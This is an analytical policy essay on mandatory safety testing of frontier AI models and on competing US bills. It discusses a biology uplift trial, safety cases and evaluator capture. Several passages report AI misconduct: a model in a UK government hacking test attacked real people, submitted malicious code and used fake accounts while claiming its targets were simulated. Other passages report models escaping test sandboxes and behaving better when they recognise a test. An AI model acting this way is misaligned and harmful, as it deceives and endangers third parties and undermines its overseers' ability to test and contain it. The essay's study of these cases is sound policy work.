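The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before being randomly assigned to one of two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

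The participants then worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The main ones were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a type of virus that researchers use to deliver genes. Nobody gave them a method, and they had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant chemicals. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

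Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three main tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

The interval is so wide because almost everyone failed. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence of no difference.

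Some of the other results point towards a small benefit. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the other group succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining the data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned in advance.

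This trial is not evidence that today's models are safe. It tested models from mid-2025, which often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. A later model that designs sequences correctly would remove one of the main obstacles. By September 2026, Anthropic had concluded that its newest model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. The trial also tested beginners working alone, so it provides little evidence about a trained biologist who needs help with one difficult step.

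The study does not support alarm about the models it tested either. After eight weeks with unfiltered models and a fully equipped laboratory, only 4 of 77 people had completed the sequence, and they were still far from having a weapon. The interval makes a tenfold increase in success very unlikely. Yet the best models of the time already outperformed experts on written biology tests, so a regulator that relied on those tests alone would probably have overestimated how much the models could help a beginner.

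Suppose a law prohibited the release of any model that more than doubled a novice's chance of success. The developers could not use this trial to show that their models stayed below the limit, because the interval extends to 2.62, and their critics could not use it to show that the models exceeded the limit. The decision would therefore have depended on the law's default, even though the experiment was careful and, according to Hong and colleagues, the largest public one of its kind.

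Trials like this are also too slow to be a condition of release. The laboratory work ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared the following February, when developers already had newer models. Such trials are more useful for checking the quick tests. Researchers can compare how the models in a trial scored on a written test with how much those models helped people in the laboratory, and use the comparison to judge what a high score by the next model means.

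### A hazardous test: Mythos 5 and the British institute

In July 2026 a government test of AI models' hacking ability led to attacks on people who had no part in it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had given several models a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters off and access to the open internet.

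On July 28 the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems and contained the incident within about an hour. The institute had run the exercise 122 times, and in 10 of those runs a model had taken action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

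In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. This is a supply-chain attack, which aims to reach a program's users by corrupting a component the program depends on. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI (2026) found no real-world harm. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

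Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 10% to 35%. Even at 10%, the behaviour was common under those conditions. A few dozen runs can reveal a frequent fault, although thousands of clean runs cannot rule out a rare one.

It is less clear how far the result applies to ordinary use. The institute had switched off safeguards that Anthropic's public models run with and had connected the model to the internet. It acknowledged that its own choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. Mythos 5 also often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. If that was a genuine mistake, the result might mainly show that the model was bad at telling a test from reality.

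The institute's researchers examined that excuse by recreating the exercise in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, found that the model gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar results. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

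That seems right, since a model that easily persuades itself that people are not real is dangerous whether or not the belief is sincere. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better in the recreated exercise, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or awareness of the test. Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave better than they would in ordinary use, so a pass proves less. If the test in the earlier example caught half as many dangerous models for this reason, a model that passed would have a 3.4% chance of being dangerous instead of 1.2%.

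The incident also matters when drafting a mandate, because a law that requires more tests will lead more organisations to run dangerous models without safeguards. Other testers have also had trouble containing them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests that an outside partner had built. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

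Anthropic found three of those cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed some of the relevant records. The company discovered the fourth case only after it began assembling transcripts for METR, the outside evaluator. Having to show its records to an outsider evidently helped it find its mistake. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity.

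A testing law should therefore set rules for the testers as well as the developers. It could require isolated networks, live monitoring and prompt reports of any escape. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. This makes the tests safer but somewhat less realistic, so testers may have to build convincing copies of the internet services that an attacker would use.

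### "Nobody can say what proof of safety would be"

These cases seem to support an old objection to the safety-first rule, that a developer cannot prove its model is safe. A pass can leave a real chance of danger, a laboratory trial can produce an interval too wide to use, and a model may behave well because it has noticed the test. Supporters of the rule have conceded that they can't say exactly what evidence would be enough.

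The usual answer is a safety case, which combines several kinds of evidence instead of relying on one decisive test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar structure. One part argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known faults is low, and that severe unknown faults are very unlikely. It supports the last claim with separate arguments from experience with earlier models, the training of the current ones, and tests of their behaviour. It also lists reasons the argument might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

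A critic can attack a particular step in such an argument, which is harder to do with a general assurance that the model is safe. Suppose a company argues that there is a 2% chance that its model has a serious hidden fault, a 10% chance that monitoring would miss it, and a 10% chance that the network barriers would then fail. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 1 in 5,000. But a model that can deceive a monitor may also be good at getting through barriers. If the two safeguards always fail together, the chance rises to 1 in 500. A reviewer could accept every figure and still reject the conclusion until the company showed that the safeguards fail independently.

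Anthropic's report mostly uses phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated", so a reader cannot multiply the likelihoods like this. Using such phrases may be more honest than inventing precise figures, but it leaves more to the judgment of whoever decides whether the argument is good enough.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. It still thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

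The objection is therefore correct if "proof" means certainty, or even the confidence that engineers have in an airliner. But the law often imposes burdens of proof without defining exactly what will meet them. Juries, for example, reach verdicts without a formula for reasonable doubt. A regulator could reject a safety case for specific defects, such as tests that left out tools every customer would have, and accept one if the developer had answered the serious criticisms. The developer would still face some uncertainty about the outcome. That is a real drawback, though a right of appeal would reduce it.

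### "Release is the wrong moment"

Another objection is that testing before release comes too late. Companies use their models internally first, and several of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that the public could not use. The Hugging Face hack in July began during one of OpenAI's internal tests. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. A law that applied only to releases would not have required testing that model.

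A smaller escape followed on September 20. A research model that was supposed to be offline found a configuration error and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected it within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the work. It then paused training and testing of its most capable models until October 1. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which the company's AI agents had escaped test environments, and asked the court to order safeguards.

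These incidents are good evidence that release is too late for the first test. They do not show that testing is useless, because a company can test a model before its own staff use it. OpenAI now does this. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, employee use and release to outsiders, and requires the model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before each move.

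During research, OpenAI assumes that it can't yet rely on a model to behave well, so it trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors everything they do. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out. If a model reaches the internet, the system now pauses the work automatically. A separate control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In September, the delay came from deciding to stop, so the automatic pause is probably the more important of the two changes.

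Risk increases greatly when staff begin using the model, because it can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. EconoTimes reports that before this happens, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Some of these tests replay records of employees' programming work to see what the new model would have done. 日本時事新聞 adds that the company installs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public.

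This gives lawmakers a practical way to define when to regulate. They could require a test before a model leaves the isolated research environment, even if only employees will use it. Requiring one before any use at all would be much harder, because developers have to run a model to test it, and they run it constantly during training. A test before employees use the model would be less complete than one before release, since the company might still be training the model and building its safeguards. The law would therefore need to require a shorter test before staff use and a fuller one before release.

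OpenAI's review is limited because OpenAI conducts it. An internal advisory group can examine the decisions and a board committee oversees them, but the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* let the company's leaders reject the advisory group's recommendations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a recent pilot in which four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. It is voluntary, but it suggests that outsiders can begin pre-release testing before the product is finished.

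Inspecting internal use would be more intrusive than testing products. Officials would see unreleased models and trade secrets, and some internal models will never be sold. This is a reason to limit an early test to the most capable models, but hardly a reason to exempt them, since a model that hacks another company does the same damage whether or not it is on the market.

### "Monitoring after release finds more"

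Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, argues that governments should focus on what AI systems do rather than what they are capable of doing. He notes that every person is capable of committing a crime, but we don't imprison everyone as a precaution. In *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, Stoica (2026) proposes regulating AI systems through continuous, independent assessment after release.

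His best argument is that no tester can foresee every task, tool and setting in which people will use a general-purpose model. After testers approve a model, someone may connect it to a tool that didn't exist during testing. Tests can also miss rare failures. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses will probably not appear in a test with 10,000 trials, but it would occur about 100 times a day in a model used 10 million times a day. Amazon's method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, for example, became known only after the launch.

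The comparison with imprisonment is less convincing. A company that has to test a model loses some time and money, which is far less serious than a prison sentence. Stoica himself says society regulates driving and medicine through "baseline qualifications" as well as later oversight, and a surgeon has to qualify before operating on anyone. Also, unlike a person, a model can run as millions of copies at once, all with the same fault.

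Stoica would keep tests before release as a baseline, so on testing he and supporters of a mandate differ mainly in emphasis. They disagree more about his proposal to target "demonstrable harms." If a government may act only after harm has occurred, monitoring becomes a way of enforcing a rule that danger must be proven first. That rule works for a model that occasionally gives bad tax advice, but not for one that could help someone start an epidemic.

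Monitoring could catch some dangers earlier if it counted near misses as well as harm. OpenAI already reviews alerts from employees' use of a model before releasing it, and afterwards looks for patterns of misuse across several accounts. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats fixed tests, monitoring and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour as separate sources of evidence with different weaknesses. A release to a small group of customers can also serve as a test if the company has decided in advance which results would make it stop.

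But monitoring works only if someone can see what the model does. A company can watch requests to its own servers, although a careful user may split a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions and do the rest in an unmonitored laboratory. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see how people use it on their own computers, so testers have to find most of the dangers before release.

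## The competing US bills of 2025 and 2026

After the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that the government had no clear answer for who should make such a decision or what evidence should trigger it. Lawmakers and AI companies proposed several answers in 2025 and 2026. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had already introduced a testing bill in September 2025. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on June 2, 2026, and Anthropic published its own framework eight days later. In July, three Republicans and three Democrats in the House sponsored the FRONTIER Act. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers.

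All five proposals would require the biggest developers to undergo some kind of outside evaluation, but none would require an authority to approve every new model before release.

| Proposal | What triggers the duty | Who evaluates | Who can stop a model | What they must show | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Training above 10^26 operations | Department of Energy | The government | That the developer did not take part or withheld information | No deadline for tests and no passing score |
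| OpenAI's blueprint | A threshold still to be defined | CAISI | Nobody | Not applicable | The developer may release the model |
| Anthropic's framework | Training above 10^25 operations, plus high AI revenue or research spending | The developer and an independent evaluator | An agency, directly or through a court | That the evaluation is missing or inadequate, or found a significant risk of catastrophe | A missing evaluation can lead to a ban on further releases |
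| FRONTIER Act | Training above 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger companies | The developer and, for the largest companies, a licensed verifier | The Commerce Secretary | "Adequate evidence" of an imminent catastrophic risk | Release goes ahead, and emergency orders lapse unless renewed |
| Anthropic's October draft | Work on frontier models | The developer and a registered evaluator | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | A foreseeable and imminent risk above a set level of harm | The model stays available |

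### When taking part is enough

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, officially the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, sounds like the strictest of the five. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Nobody could deploy a model above the threshold without complying, and a developer that did so would owe at least $1 million a day.

To comply, however, a developer only has to take part in the programme and hand over what the department asks for, which may include the model's code, weights and training data. A company could still release a model that did alarmingly badly in the tests, because the bill penalises only failure to take part or to disclose information. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within about a year, so part of the bill's purpose is to collect evidence for a later law, as in California.

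OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate a frontier model before release. But CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, according to Khan's provision-by-provision analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. Suppose the deadline is 30 days, a proper evaluation takes one team 25 days, and CAISI has three teams. If five companies submit models in the same week, two of the models could go on sale with at most a few days of testing.

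The blueprint would also require companies to explain why a model's remaining risks are appropriately managed. This gives the developer something to prove, but nobody has the power to reject the explanation before release. Deterrence would have to depend mostly on liability for severe harm, which Khan notes the blueprint covers in a single principle. OpenAI's request that autumn for evaluation "gates" suggests it may now accept something stricter.

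### Anthropic's menu of powers

The framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside Amodei's essay covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test for the four dangers Amodei listed and publish a risk report every six months. An independent evaluator with access to the company's most capable models would then review the unredacted report and publish any disagreement with the report's conclusions.

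Anthropic did not settle on one way of blocking unsafe models. It offered lawmakers a range of options, under which an agency could act if it found one of four violations:

- The developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not sufficiently qualified or disinterested.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job well.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

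Only the last of these requires anyone to find that a model is dangerous. Under the other three, the agency could prohibit further releases because the evidence was missing or inadequate. A developer that gave its evaluator two days and a restricted version of the model therefore could not benefit from the gaps in the evidence. But if a thorough evaluation put the chance of a biological catastrophe between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, the outcome would depend on whether the evaluator called that risk "significant".

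The framework also limits the agency. Under one option, the agency would have to find one of the four violations and could not rely on its own opinion of the risk. Under another, it would have to sue to obtain any remedy. In an emergency it could impose a temporary remedy, which would lapse unless a court upheld it within a set period. These limits would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked, but the first would also stop the agency from acting on a danger that both the developer and the evaluator had missed.

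### What the FRONTIER Act asks of verifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives larger developers more duties. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on the model's risks by the time it is released, and must report any critical safety incident within 72 hours. A company with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also register with the Commerce Department, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year. The registration is for the company, which does not need permission for each model.

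That auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework. Companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over the same period would also need an independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The department would license these verifiers. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval.

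Precautions are legally "good enough" if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Wasil and colleagues instead proposed fixed limits on risk. For example, a model with $50 billion in anticipated benefits and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster would pass the legal test, because the expected harm is $10 billion. But its risk would be 100 times the 1 in 100,000 limit that Wasil and colleagues gave as an illustration for biological weapons.

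A test of this kind lets regulators take account of a medical breakthrough, which a fixed limit ignores. But suppose a $10 million filter would reduce the expected harm in this example from $10 billion to $1 billion. The company should install it, but the test wouldn't require it to, because the model already passes. A better standard would also require precautions that cost much less than the harm they prevent.

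The definition also leaves open how to count benefits. A model might help customers earn $50 billion when they could have earned $49 billion with a rival's model. It could pass if the verifier counts the full $50 billion but fail if the verifier counts only the additional $1 billion. On the other side of the comparison, the bill excludes information that people can already get elsewhere, but not information that they can get only from other AI models.

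The verifier makes this judgment, and the bill does not formally require the developer to prove anything to it. The developer must open its records, systems and staff to the verifier, whose report must describe any limits on its access. If the verifier finds a weakness and recommends a correction, the developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether the response is adequate. The Commerce Department gets the results. The bill does not itself require the developer to make the correction, but it directs the department to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action".

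Verifiers would have a good reason to report problems, because they would lose their licence if a model they had verified fell short, unless they had identified the fault and the developer had failed to fix it. But the developer would choose which licensed verifier to hire, and verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the licence is most of what they would have to lose.

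A verifier must report at least every six months, but the bill does not tie those reports to releases. A company could release a new model the week after a favourable report, and the next report might not come for almost six months unless the department demanded an earlier assessment. But the verifier must also consider models that the company uses only internally, such as the ones that hacked Hugging Face. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told Axios that regular assessments of the most capable models inside each company, perhaps every quarter, would be better than a check at release. The best rule would probably combine the two, because a schedule covers internal use and a check at release comes before the public gets access.

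### "Imminent catastrophic risk"

A separate part of the FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the figures for casualties and damage are the same.

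These definitions require an imminent risk but not an imminent disaster. If a model on sale today has a material chance of helping someone build a weapon next year, the government could argue that the risk is already present. A developer would reply that this makes "imminent" meaningless, since every catastrophic risk from a released model would qualify. Congress could avoid years of litigation by choosing one of these readings in the text.

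The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based only on a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary could skip this if there was no time. The developer could request a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supported it. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and sooner if the developer got an early decision. To keep the model offline, the Secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed on a new finding.

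The government would therefore have the burden of proof, but the standard would be low, and the Secretary or someone the Secretary appoints would conduct the hearing. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional claims. They could overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

The FRONTIER Act would still have improved on the process used in June 2026, because it would have entitled Anthropic to the information the government relied on. The company had complained that officials gave it only verbal evidence. But the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so the whole suspension could have taken place under a provisional order without a judge considering whether the evidence was sound.

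The bill would also make its emergency procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could then no longer use export controls in safety disputes, though they could still try to by giving a different reason, such as keeping a technology away from a foreign rival.

### A danger-first rule inside a testing mandate

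The draft that leaked in October would have made models much harder to block. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic confirmed to Bloomberg that the bill represented the proposals in its June framework (*Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, 2026).

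Independent evaluators would examine the companies' models and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that even after such a report, the department would have to make its own detailed case, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had defended SB 1047, objected that the court would not be required to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

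The leaked draft combines a testing mandate with a danger-first rule. Developers would have to accept an evaluation even if no one had shown that their models were dangerous, but a model would stay on the market until the government proved the danger. By all accounts of the draft, the government could block a model only for imminent danger. If the evidence put the chance of a biological catastrophe between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, the department would almost certainly lose, because it could hardly call such a catastrophe imminent. By contrast, Anthropic's June framework included the option of blocking releases when an evaluation was missing or inadequate.

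In the Chinese commentary *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, 陈 (2026) observes that no publicly disclosed AI safety incident would have reached the draft's threshold. A power to prevent catastrophes should rarely be used, so a high threshold is not in itself a fault. But courts would have no past cases to guide them, and the government would have to prove that the first catastrophe was about to happen.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded to the critics in a statement quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said courts should apply "a meaningful standard" to protect against abuse of a power to halt models, but agreed that the standard must not be so high that nobody uses the power. He compared the procedure to emergency action over chemicals or workplace hazards, and pointed out that the figures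 for deaths and damage came from California law.

SB 53 uses the same figures to define the risks that a developer must describe in its framework, while Anthropic's draft uses them to define what the government must prove before a court will stop a model. A threshold that is sensible for deciding what a company should write about may be too high for deciding when to intervene, particularly with the word "imminent" added.

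Mowshowitz argues that frontier AI needs the opposite order, in which the government takes the model down first and the parties argue afterwards. He reasons that some AI disasters, unlike most workplace accidents, would be permanent. He also warns that an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

Anthropic's fear of abuse is reasonable after what happened in June, and so is Mowshowitz's fear of delay. The June framework addressed both with a temporary order that lapses unless a court upholds it. Congress could take the fast provisional order from the FRONTIER Act and require the department to convince a judge to uphold it within, say, two weeks.

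### Who benefits when companies write the rules

OpenAI and Anthropic have each proposed regulations that would apply to themselves. When Anthropic's framework appeared, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the company would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. 陈 similarly argues that under the October draft, established companies can adapt at the lowest cost, while newcomers face a high cost of entry. Khan calls the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint a "tollbooth" that a start-up would reach just as it tried to enter the frontier.

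Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. This can happen when large companies support either strict rules that their smaller rivals can't afford or rules so weak that they change nothing. A high threshold for coverage is a good defence against the first kind of capture. If a verifier under the FRONTIER Act cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, that would be 0.6% of average development spending for the smallest company that needed one, and smaller developers would not need one.

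The October draft looks more like the second kind of capture. Its critics complained that it was too easy on Anthropic and its competitors. The draft let evaluators certify their own qualifications and let developers pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, expected auditors to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price.

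Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a serious problem and each of five evaluators has an independent 80% chance of objecting to it. If an agency assigns one evaluator at random, the model has a 20% chance of escaping objection. If the developer can find out all five evaluators' views and hire the most lenient, that chance rises to 67%, even though every evaluator is honest and fairly competent. Anthropic's June framework had proposed random assignment, public ratings and a common fund to pay evaluators. The FRONTIER Act relies on licensing and an annual Government Accountability Office report on whether the verifiers are still independent. Neither would stop a developer from choosing the most lenient licensed firm.

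The companies disagree about what they want, which makes a simple account of regulatory capture less plausible. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supported the AI provisions of a Massachusetts bill, while OpenAI objected and suggested something closer to the Illinois law. Rejecting every rule that a company supports would also be a poor defence against capture, because a company could then kill any bill by endorsing it. A better test is whether a provision would still make sense if a disinterested person had written it. The June proposal for random assignment easily passes that test, but self-certification does not.

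### How a weak law can do harm

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), by the computer scientists Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, uses a theoretical model to suggest that a weak law can do harm. In the model, one company builds a general-purpose AI system and a second adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Both can spend money on safety and performance, and they share the revenue from the finished product. The government sets a minimum level of safety before they start.

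Suppose that, without a law, the developer brings the model's safety to 6 on some scale and the medical company raises it to 8. Lawmakers now require the medical company alone to reach 7. The developer can then stop at 4, because the law obliges the medical company to make up the difference. Before the law, the developer could not stop at 4, because the medical company might have left the product below 7 and customers would have paid less for it. Now the medical company raises the product to 7 and stops. The law has therefore reduced safety from 8 to 7, even though both companies obey it.

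The effect comes from regulating only the company at the end of the chain. When Laufer and colleagues applied sufficiently strong standards to both companies in their model, safety and performance could both improve, and both companies could be better off, because each could rely on the other to do its share. The model is therefore a better argument against Andrew Ng's recommendation to regulate only the uses of AI than against the federal proposals, which put duties on developers. The result is theoretical, and nobody has measured how large the effect is in the real AI industry.

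A federal law can backfire more directly by replacing better state laws. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act would still override state rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks. Hashim expects the overridden rules to include the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

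The timing adds to the problem because the FRONTIER Act sets no delay for overriding state law but would give large developers a year to publish their frameworks. The largest would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the department licensed the first one able to take a client. If licensing took nine months, they could wait 21 months after the law passed. Illinois could not enforce its audits in the meantime. Khan found the same danger in OpenAI's blueprint and called it a sequencing problem. Congress could solve it by leaving each state rule in force until its federal replacement was working.

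The bill's thresholds have a similar flaw. The department may raise the amounts of computation, revenue and spending that bring a developer under the law, but it may not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation, Congress will have to pass another law to cover those developers, and the states will not be able to fill the gap.

The federal proposals are stronger than state law in some respects. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the FRONTIER Act, notes that three of the Act's four kinds of critical safety incident count even if they cause no harm. One of the three is loss of control of a model, which would probably have covered the Hugging Face hack that California's law did not cover.

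### Rivals in China

Opponents of a mandate often argue that it would handicap the United States while Chinese developers carried on. Trump raised a similar worry when he cancelled the May signing. The concern deserves an answer, because a Chinese lead in AI could affect military power as well as profits, and an American law does little to make Chinese models safer.

How much a mandate would reduce the American lead over China depends on whether it delays only releases or also training. Suppose American companies are 26 weeks ahead and a test holds up each release by two weeks. If the companies keep training their next models during the tests, their lead in products falls to 24 weeks and stays there. If each test also delays the start of the next model by two weeks, the lead shrinks by ten weeks over five generations. Lawmakers who worry about China should therefore let testing run alongside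 other work and be more careful about rules that suspend training.

Most of the proposals would cause less delay than that. The FRONTIER Act has no waiting period, and OpenAI's blueprint lets a company release its model when the deadline passes. Requiring approval for every model would put the lead at greater risk, particularly if officials took months to decide.

Releasing a model also helps competitors, who can study it and train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Stealing a model would help them even more. Anthropic's framework would require developers to protect their models from theft and would set up channels for reporting distillation. Such security rules help preserve an American lead, so a law that combined them with testing might leave the country better placed against China than no law would.

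China's open-weight models would largely escape an American law, as they would a British one, but that does not justify leaving the most capable models untested, since most of them are American. The United States would also find it hard to ask China to test its models while refusing to require tests at home.

### Whether the government could do the work

A testing law needs people who can run the tests or at least recognise a bad test. Khan points out that researchers have no agreed way to measure some of the dangers named in OpenAI's blueprint, including loss of control and AI's ability to improve itself. The blueprint leaves CAISI to develop methods for measuring them later, with the companies it will evaluate. An agency that depends on the companies for staff, methods and access to models will find it hard to disagree with them.

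According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the 269-page draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have given CAISI a basis in statute and its own funding. The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers instead, and gives a new under secretary of commerce 180 days to write the rules for licensing them. The act lets the Commerce Department charge fees to cover the cost of registering companies, but includes no money for judging verifiers' methods or for the technical work behind an emergency order.

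With private verifiers, the government needs fewer specialists, but it still needs some, because an official who can't evaluate a model may also struggle to evaluate a verifier. Khan suggests that with only about five frontier companies, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a new industry of assessors. Money need not be an obstacle, since a budget of $100 million a year split among five companies would cost each $20 million, a small amount for a company that spends billions on development. Hiring specialists is harder because the companies can outbid the government.

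The effect of a staff shortage depends on what happens to models the agency hasn't tested. Under OpenAI's blueprint, models would be released untested if CAISI were understaffed. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called in December for an agency with FDA-like powers. If that agency had to approve each model, a shortage could delay safe ones. A lack of staff is therefore a strong reason not to require approval immediately. It is a weaker objection to publication and outside audits, which Congress could require while the agency was still recruiting.

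### After the midterms

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, and it was still there in September. That summer one of its sponsors, the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, pressed for hearings after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. CFO Dive quotes her as saying, "We can't run AI safety on the honor system."

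The Senate seemed more promising for a while. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) cited sources who said that only an unfinished bill from Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republicans Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune had a chance of passing before 2027. Talks on that bill have since stalled. Anthropic has promised to revise the part of its own draft that overrides state law, and Cimino said the company wanted to keep discussing the standard for blocking a model.

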